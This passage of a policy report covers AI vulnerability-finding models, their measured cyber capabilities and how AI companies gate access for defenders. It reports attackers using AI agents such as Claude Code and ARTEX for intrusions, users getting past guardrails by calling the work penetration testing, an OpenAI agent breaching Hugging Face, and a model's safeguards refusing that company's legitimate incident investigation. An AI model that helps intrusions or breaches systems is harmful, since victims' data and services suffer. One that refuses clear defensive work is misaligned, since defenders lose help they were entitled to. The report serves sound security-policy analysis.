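# Keeping AI vulnerability-finding tools in defensive hands: access, control and accountability

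## What can AI do with software flaws, and why does control matter?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading another customer's records or taking over the computer on which a program runs. Until recently, finding a serious one was slow work for a fairly small number of skilled people, some of whom wanted to repair the software and some of whom wanted to break into it. AI models can now do much of that work. A cyber-capable model is one that can find vulnerabilities and build working attacks on them with little human help. Since early 2026, AI companies and governments have tried to get such models to defenders first and to keep them from attackers. (A defender is a person or organisation that secures software or networks it owns, maintains or has permission to test.)

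### The life of one vulnerability

In 2026 the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model against real products, and the model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database system. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over a network could use the flaw to run commands on it and access its data. The flaw affected several release lines, including the newest. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or that someone attacks before a repair exists. The model also built an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm.

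Irregular began privately reporting the flaws it found and left the technical details out of its public account, because some of the flaws might still be in systems people use. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix is released or a deadline has passed.

From there, the process is usually the same. The maker reproduces the problem, works out which versions have it and writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The maker then releases the patch with a notice, and the flaw gets a public entry in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that the American non-profit organisation MITRE launched in 1999. Each entry has a number, the affected product and a short description, so that a hospital's IT staff and the company that sells them security software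 can be sure they mean the same flaw. The entry doesn't fix the flaw, and the patch protects users only once they install it, which can take a long time for a database that a business cannot easily switch off.

Attackers can exploit a flaw at every stage of this process. Before it is reported, anyone else who finds it can use it, and nobody is watching for it. This remains true until the patch is released, and the report could also leak during that time. When the flaw is made public, defenders learn that they must act, but attackers also learn which product to examine and roughly what is wrong with it. Unpatched machines are still as vulnerable as before, and more people now know about the flaw.

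The first and last stages can be very long. Dan Jarvis, speaking as the UK's security minister, said that Anthropic's model Mythos had found critical flaws that human experts and automatic tools had missed for over two decades. But in the same speech, covered in Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*, he blamed out-of-date systems and missing basic protections for most of the risk to companies.

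### One skill, two uses

Suppose a researcher tells a program's maintainers that it crashes when it opens a certain file. Many crashes are harmless, but some let an attacker take over the machine, and it can be hard to tell from the code alone which kind this is. A working exploit shows that the crash is dangerous, so professionals who fix software often build one before they report a flaw, or ask to see one before they drop other work to fix it. Unfortunately, an attacker could use the same exploit against the program's users.

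OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of how often GPT-6 Astra could turn published software flaws into exploits. The company gave the model 20 recent, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model discovered two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the maintainers. A criminal who set the same task and got the same output would have had two unknown flaws and a method for using them.

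Defence and attack differ here mostly in permission and in what the person does afterwards, neither of which shows up in the code. Some work is less shared, since defenders can write a patch without an exploit, and hiding from a security team is useful mainly to an intruder (or to someone paid to imitate one). But both sides need to find flaws and show that they matter, so a company that trained a model not to do this would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Two British pilot schemes, for example, have used frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

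### How far the models have come

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete many steps in sequence and move from machine to machine, as an intruder would.

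Scores on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

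Exercises test one skill at a time, though, so the cyber range results are more informative. AISI built a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, which runs from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

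Those figures were out of date within weeks. A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In its narrow set of cyber tests, AISI found that the length of the tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded that trend.

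These results are weaker evidence about real networks than they appear, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

So AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planned no route through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that the range took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI used it. The UK's AI minister said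 nobody had expected a solution until 2027. The runs were also inexpensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the doubts about the April tests no longer apply, because Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines and no prepared path. The largest doubt remains, because no security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the models. The test was also easier in smaller ways, since AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, the machines lacked the latest patches, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that would normally block such requests, so the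 test measured what they can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve the results. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the findings do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This seems fair, since the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, as Haigh noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

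Testers have tried the models on products that people use, as well as in simulations. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find zero-days of every severity level and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has put in this class. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer beneath. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

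Irregular's results are more mixed. Its main suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Success on the challenges rated hard rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This finding and OpenAI's account can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two sets of tests used different targets and set-ups. Astra scored 52% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, which is mildly reassuring because its predecessor scored 51%.

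In its September 2026 system card (the safety document published with a release), Anthropic describes the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the strongest of any model it had released up to then. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost every test, including tests of building exploits and finding flaws in open-source software. These comparisons are between Anthropic's own models, so they do not show how Mythos 5.1 would compare with Astra. AISI expects to test other companies' models too, and putting Anthropic's and Google's through Zero Energy would allow a direct comparison.

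### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign it had detected that September. Knutsson summarises the main findings in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*. A group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few major decisions, though outsiders have little means of checking that estimate. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or mistaking public information for secrets.

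A year later, this sort of automation no longer required a state's resources. In July 2026 a GitHub user published ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in, and said it was only for authorised testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect one. The FBI found that they mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which showed no obvious guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing. The author took the tool down in October, but copies still circulate.

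AI-enabled attacks have caused real harm, but their scale and the role AI played are not always confirmed. One ARTEX campaign stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another involved more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service, but that figure covers attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. In late November 2026, an attack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it AI-enabled, and some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The government is still investigating and has not named the AI tools or methods involved.

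The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* explains that AI changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. The NCSC says the weaknesses exploited were not new, and the tools gave the attackers no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

In tests, the strongest models find flaws that nobody knew about, but the recent attacks that the NCSC describes mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders could already have closed. Restricting the strongest models would have done little against ARTEX's users, who were mostly content with cheaper ones. Haigh's advice to patch within hours, not days, is a better defence against them. This pattern offers little reassurance, though, because the public record probably undercounts attacks through unknown flaws, which are harder to notice. Haigh also expects models with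 Astra's cyber skills to be available in 2027 as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify outside the maker's control.

AI companies have already begun restricting access to these capabilities, although the evidence is still incomplete. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber functions to approved users. Any such arrangement needs rules for who may use the model and how they prove that they are defenders. It is not obvious whether the company that built the model, a government or somebody else should decide this. The people who run the arrangement will also usually be the ones who report how well it is going, so it is unclear how outsiders would know whether it works.

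## What does it mean to give defenders the advantage?

A company that has built a cyber-capable model can release it to everyone, keep it to itself, or let only some people use it. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out a method for choosing those people. It calls the approach differential access, which means shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

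Giving defenders the advantage means helping them use AI capabilities as well as blocking misuse. Developers have already trained models to refuse to write malware, which keeps a skill from some attackers but doesn't help defenders, such as a hospital's software supplier, use it. IAPS complained that developers often judged a capability by the harm people could do with it, without checking which defenders could safely use it. Under differential access, a developer restricts some users and recruits others by offering early access, discounts or technical help.

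### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. *Differential technology development* (2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, and argued that it can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

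AI that finds software flaws doesn't fit this plan well. A government can fund vaccines and hold back pathogens, but the same cyber-capable model can help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom thought that a development which helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it and gain a lead over their opponents. Differential access roughly turns that exception into a policy, since it changes only who gets the technology first.

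A more recent, related idea is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) asks people to build technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power, because he thinks those authorities are often the source of the danger. He wants protection that doesn't depend on the good guys being in charge. Restricted access does depend on that, because a company or a government decides who the good guys are. So a supporter of d/acc can share the aim of differential access and still dislike its tighter forms.

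### How a developer would choose

IAPS gives developers six steps. The developer measures the model's cyber capabilities, sets a goal, assesses possible defenders and selects some, and decides how restrictive to be. It then settles organisational questions, such as who gets early access and at what price. Finally, it builds technical controls, including identity checks, limits on what each user can ask for, and monitoring.

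The first step is to measure a model's capability, which IAPS uses as a stand-in for risk because risk is much harder to estimate. IAPS borrows a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (a human expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A developer should go by a model's highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer should also have a narrow goal for giving access, because a goal like "fewer flaws in open-source software" could justify including almost anyone. If the goal is to clean up existing libraries, access should go to the researchers who examine them, and if it is to prevent new flaws, to the programmers who write the code.

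The developer then picks from three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them. One, called Promote Access, suits lower-risk abilities. The developer releases the model widely, perhaps with downloadable weights, and encourages people to use it. A school district's only IT administrator could run such a model to look for badly configured machines, without having to apply for access.

Manage Access sorts users into tiers. In IAPS's example, a company that makes operating systems gets nearly everything, including the ability to automate whole attacks. A small security firm can have the model write a proof-of-concept exploit (a minimal demonstration that a flaw is dangerous), but not a detailed plan of attack against a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against this kind of work.

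Deny by Default is for models that could give an ordinary criminal the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders can use such a model, under continuous monitoring. A typical user might be a vetted engineer at a cloud company, working in an environment the developer controls. IAPS treated this situation as hypothetical in 2025, but Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview came close to it the following year.

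### Which defenders come first

IAPS sorts defenders into three groups, or archetypes, by their maturity and criticality. Maturity is how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can adopt a new tool. Criticality is how much everyone else depends on that organisation.

Keystone Defenders are both mature and critical. Microsoft is one, because more than a billion devices run its software and a single Windows patch protects everyone who installs it. These companies have their own reasons to adopt AI, but IAPS doubts that the market alone will get them to adopt it before attackers do.

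Low-Maturity Critical Actors matter just as much and are far harder to help. The operator of a gas pipeline may have decades-old control equipment, networks deliberately cut off from the internet, strict rules about changing anything, and no staff who know AI. IAPS therefore suggests reaching such operators through the companies that supply and protect them. These operators may also need other help more urgently than a tool that finds flaws. IAPS looked at five cyber incidents involving critical infrastructure and judged that bad configuration was the main problem in all of them. In the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, for example, the remote-access system did not require a second proof of identity, which a model that finds zero-days would not have fixed.

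Force Multipliers are mature but less critical defenders, such as university laboratories and independent researchers who report flaws for a reward. They can adopt a tool quickly and use it on software that everyone shares. But there are too many of them for a developer to monitor easily, so IAPS ranks them behind the other two groups and expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jump.

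All of this depends on who counts as a defender. In *The definition of cyber "defense"*, Rohlf (2025) objected that AI policy discussions often include only the people who watch running systems and respond to break-ins, leaving out the engineers who design software and look for problems before anyone uses it. A policy based on this narrow meaning could slow those engineers down while doing nothing about attackers. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the IAPS ranking, which puts software makers at the top. However, IAPS acknowledges a different problem with its ranking. A developer that favours some security companies over their rivals is also interfering in a market, and may face problems under competition law.

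### Four schemes

IAPS sketches four schemes to show how the choices fit together. The most open, which falls under Promote Access, is an accelerator for companies that protect critical infrastructure. For example, the AI developer would give early access and higher usage limits to a start-up whose product watches for intruders in electricity substations, and the government would provide a realistic place to test the product. Permission to use the model is only a small part of the help, because the start-up's main difficulty is turning a prototype into something a power company will install.

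A scheme for security researchers falls under Manage Access. For example, a freelancer who looks for flaws in open-source libraries proves her identity, logs in with a hardware key and agrees to detailed logging. The AI developer then turns off, for her account, the filter that blocks other customers' requests for exploits. IAPS thinks governments may have to offer some legal protection, because a developer could otherwise fear liability for what the researcher does.

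The "rapid response force" is also a form of Manage Access, but for a small group of Keystone Defenders. For example, Apple's engineers might use the model to look for flaws in the next version of the iPhone's operating system before releasing it. Users would not need to install a patch for any flaw fixed at that stage.

Under Deny by Default, the operator of a very powerful model could keep the model to itself and offer only its services. It might attack a cloud company's network, with the company's permission, and then explain which attacks worked. The company would learn where it is weak without having access to the model. However, it would have to let a powerful outsider into sensitive systems, and if the operator is an intelligence agency, the company may reasonably worry that the agency will use some of the flaws itself.

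### What has to be true for this to work

To gain an advantage from the tool, defenders need the capacity to act on what it finds. A model first produces a list of suspected flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the work of dealing with each one into five parts: identifying the suspected flaw, checking it, showing that it matters, preparing a fix, and getting the software's maintainers to review and release that fix. AI greatly reduces the work in the early parts, but maintainers don't gain time to match, so they become the bottleneck. When Mozilla repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, more than 100 people contributed code, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. A library that two volunteers maintain at weekends doesn't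 have that many people to call on.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive benefit goes to those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a later IAPS memo, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. They think access gives defenders time but does not guarantee that they will do anything useful with it. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* points out that attackers may adopt AI faster because they face fewer rules.

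The advantage also depends on attackers not having an equally good model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, treats defenders and attackers as searching the same stock of flaws. Once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the relative capabilities of the two sides. Attackers could get such models by using open-weight ones, building their own or stealing a restricted one. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that limiting a model to a few partners makes those partners and the developer attractive targets for theft.

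It is tempting to think that equal tools would at least leave things as they were. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, built a mathematical model in which this can fail. Each unpatched flaw draws attackers, and those attackers draw others. Let κ (kappa) be the rate at which the group of attackers grows, δ the rate at which defenders discover a given flaw, μ the rate at which they can patch, and γ the rate at which new flaws appear. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

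min(δ, μ − γ) > κ.

Discovery and spare patching capacity both have to outpace the attackers' growth, and strength in one does not make up for falling short in the other. Cosandal and colleagues then multiplied AI capabilities on both sides by the same factor. Patching improved enough, but the attackers' growth overtook discovery and the expected number of exploits became infinite. This result comes from assuming that attackers keep attracting more attackers for as long as the flaw is open. If their interest fades with time, the total stays finite. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that equal AI gains on both sides are safe.

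Finally, flaws have to be limited enough in number that repairs can substantially reduce how many remain. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic about this, after Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release. Attackers used to have an advantage because a skilled person could spend months finding a single flaw that automatic tools had missed. That advantage shrinks if a model makes all such flaws easy to find. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said defenders can "finally find them all", as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports. But Mozilla weakens the claim in a footnote, which says that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

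The stock of flaws can also refill as programmers add code. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes this with an equation. If U is the number of undiscovered flaws in a system, then

dU/dt = η − d − χ,

where η (eta) is the rate at which new code and changes add flaws, d is the rate of discovery, and χ (chi) is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as somebody retiring an old program. If η is zero, the stock eventually runs out. If it isn't, discovery has to continue for as long as people keep changing the software.

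### A head start in numbers

An invented example shows which of these conditions matters most. A product has 1,000 flaws that a good model can find. Its defenders find 100 a week and can repair 40 a week, and users install each patch four weeks after its release. The head start is the time before attackers get an equally good model, and a repair counts only if users have installed it by then.

Users take four weeks to install a patch, so with a head start of 26 weeks, only the patches from the first 22 weeks are installed in time. At 40 flaws a week, that closes 880 flaws. With a head start of 13 weeks, only the patches from the first nine weeks are installed in time, which closes 360. Halving the head start cuts the number of flaws closed by more than half because the installation delay stays the same.

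Now suppose a better model doubles discovery to 200 a week. The defenders have their complete list after five weeks instead of ten, and still repair 40 flaws a week, so neither figure changes. As long as defenders find flaws faster than they repair them, the rule is:

flaws closed in time = repairs per week × (head start − installation delay),

up to the total number of flaws. The discovery rate does not appear in it.

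| Change to the example | Closed with 26 weeks | Closed with 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | 360 |
| Discovery doubles to 200 a week | 880 | 360 |
| Users install patches after two weeks | 960 | 440 |
| Repair doubles to 80 a week | 1,000 | 720 |
| New code adds 10 flaws a week, which the team repairs first | 660 | 270 |

New code lowers both figures because its flaws also take time to fix. At 40 new flaws a week, the team would never get to the original 1,000.

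The two head starts are at least roughly plausible. IAPS suggests that developers might agree to give major software makers 90 days (about 13 weeks) of early access to new tools. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite an estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones.

The example is too simple in several ways, some of which understate the defenders' advantage and some of which overstate it. It treats every flaw as equally bad, but a team that finds 100 and can repair 40 can choose the worst 40, so faster discovery is worth more than the table suggests. Faster discovery would also help directly if discovery were slower than repair. On the other hand, attackers don't wait for the head start to end. In the 26-week case, the company has released patches for all 1,000 flaws by week 25, but 120 remain open because users have not installed the patches. An attacker can study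 those patches to work out what they fix. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut software. The first successful break-in came in under four hours, far less than the four weeks users take to install a patch in the example, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

This is why the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Faghani's simulation gives some support to putting effort into repair. In a network of 260 connected systems, with vulnerabilities discovered at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.83,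 and doing both left 0.62. These scores come from a network built around hubs, so they are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that weakening connections can work better than faster repair in such networks. The simulation's inputs are assumptions, not measurements from real companies, so the order of the scores matters more than their size.

### The danger of keeping defenders out

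Restriction has a downside even when it works as intended. IAPS warns of an "offensive overhang", in which defenders go without an ability while their adversaries acquire it by other means. Defenders are then less prepared than if the developer had never restricted the model. This is most likely to hurt water utilities, schools and hospitals, which have little money for security and are already targets for attackers.

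In the invented example, each defender's head start begins when it gets access. Suppose the favoured companies have 26 weeks, and a supplier of hospital software with an identical product joins 20 weeks after them. It has six weeks left, but users install in time only the patches it produces in the first two, so it closes 80 flaws instead of 880. A supplier that joins after week 22 closes none before attackers catch up.

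An AI model's safeguards can deny help even to an obvious defender in an emergency. After an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company wanted AI help to investigate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that its first choice was Anthropic's Opus, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards led it to refuse the work. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. An organisation without the hardware or staff to run its own model might have had no AI help.

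Letting more defenders in sooner would reduce this danger, but every new user is another account that an attacker could steal. In the example, if an attacker got the model through one careless partner in week 13, every company that started at the beginning would close 360 flaws instead of 880.

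## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest cyber models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each choose which defenders may use the full cyber abilities of their models. Anthropic began by inviting organisations whose software millions of people depend on. OpenAI asked security workers to prove their identity, and Google offered a model to governments and selected customers. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted application forms, identity checks and access tiers, which set which models an approved user may use and for which cyber tasks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this control over access as a new centre of power, because a security company's success now depends partly on which models it can get.

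### Anthropic's invitations and applications

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, along with the Mythos Preview model. It had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected the partners to look for flaws in their own systems, examine finished programs without the source code, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks authorised by the system's owner). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

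On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries mostly missing from the original group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is close to what IAPS meant by criticality. But Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such abilities, far more than it could invite one by one. It couldn't release the model to all of them either, because its safeguards weren't strong and precise enough, and it knew of no other developer whose safeguards were.

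The Cyber Verification Program takes applications instead. Anthropic launched it in April with a single level of access, which covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. On 6 October it divided the programme into three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

- Defense Access covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply.
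- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. (A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.) Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Glasswing's members are moving to this tier.

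Anthropic expects a power company that only wants to protect its network to use Defense Access. Being a power company is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks meant to knock a service offline.

### OpenAI's tiers and Google's pilot

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the program checks people as well as their requests because defenders and attackers often make the same requests, so a filter that checks only the request will sometimes block honest work. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named participants including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American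 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test the model's abilities and safeguards.

In August, many defenders were still running into refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded that month by creating two tiers within Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users its general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cyber work, and suits people who write exploits or run penetration tests.

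The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Red organisations need separate approval to use it. Blue users can't get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra either, although OpenAI is working on extending them.

Google's programme started on 21 July with a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced that governments and trusted partners would use the model only through CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws. The model is small and cheap, so CodeMender can call it several times and combine the results into one report. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had published no selection criteria, so outsiders could not easily tell whether applying was worthwhile.

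Google disclosed more in September, when it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026) reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology companies whose software many others use.

| Programme or tier | Who can get in | Main permitted work | Size or limit |
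|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Invited organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, penetration testing | About 200 organisations by June |
| Anthropic Defense Access (October 2026) | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access (October 2026) | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 users per organisation |
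| Anthropic Specialized Access (October 2026) | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems | 25 users per organisation |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue (August 2026) | Organisations and individuals | Code review, incident response, malware analysis | "Thousands" of people across Blue and Red |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red (August 2026) | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Penetration testing, exploit development | As above |
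| Google's pilot (July 2026) and Fairwind (September 2026) | Governments and selected organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis, simulated attacks | More than 650 partners |

### One applicant's route through the system

Suppose a six-person firm tests hospital networks for weaknesses and wants a Claude model to help write exploits. The firm would be subject to rules that already exist.

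The firm's account administrator makes one application for the whole company. She gives Anthropic the company's legal name, address and registration number, shows a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. If she passes these checks, Anthropic knows that the company exists and that she is who she claims to be. It doesn't yet know what she wants to do, since a criminal can have a valid passport and a registered company. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) illustrates this distinction with a border official, who can believe everything a traveller says about herself and still refuse her entry. Knowing the administrator's identity is useful mainly because it gives Anthropic somebody to hold responsible later.

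Next she has to show that the firm does defensive work. A well-known testing company could cite a recent credit in the CVE list or a recognised accreditation. Her firm has neither, so it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference with the private details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

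These requirements would stop someone who recently made up a security company. They would be less effective against a patient attacker, such as a state that can afford to set up a real company and have it do honest work for a year. Anthropic also has to predict what a firm will do next using only evidence of what it has done so far.

The administrator must also attest that the firm has certain protections, including background checks on staff, computers that the firm controls, and logins that a fake website cannot capture. This attestation gives Anthropic good grounds for removing a firm that lied, but it is only the applicant's word and doesn't show that the protections work. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a check that relies less on the applicant's word, in which Google looks into an organisation's security history and whether it has behaved ethically.

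Anthropic then assigns a tier. The firm has asked for Red Team Access, which should take two weeks to get but currently takes longer because of high demand. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits, usually within two days.

A firm can also fail vetting for reasons that have little to do with its honesty. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists some of them, including a legal environment that could force the firm to hand over access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. These criteria address where the abilities might end up, and they probably exclude some sincere defenders because of the country they live in.

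Even after approval, our firm can't yet use the model on a hospital's network. Approval initially covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and the firm tests only other people's. It has to apply again to offer a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and the hospital receives a finished report. OpenAI has a similar rule, with a separate programme that lets approved partners use its models in security products and client work.

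### What changes after approval

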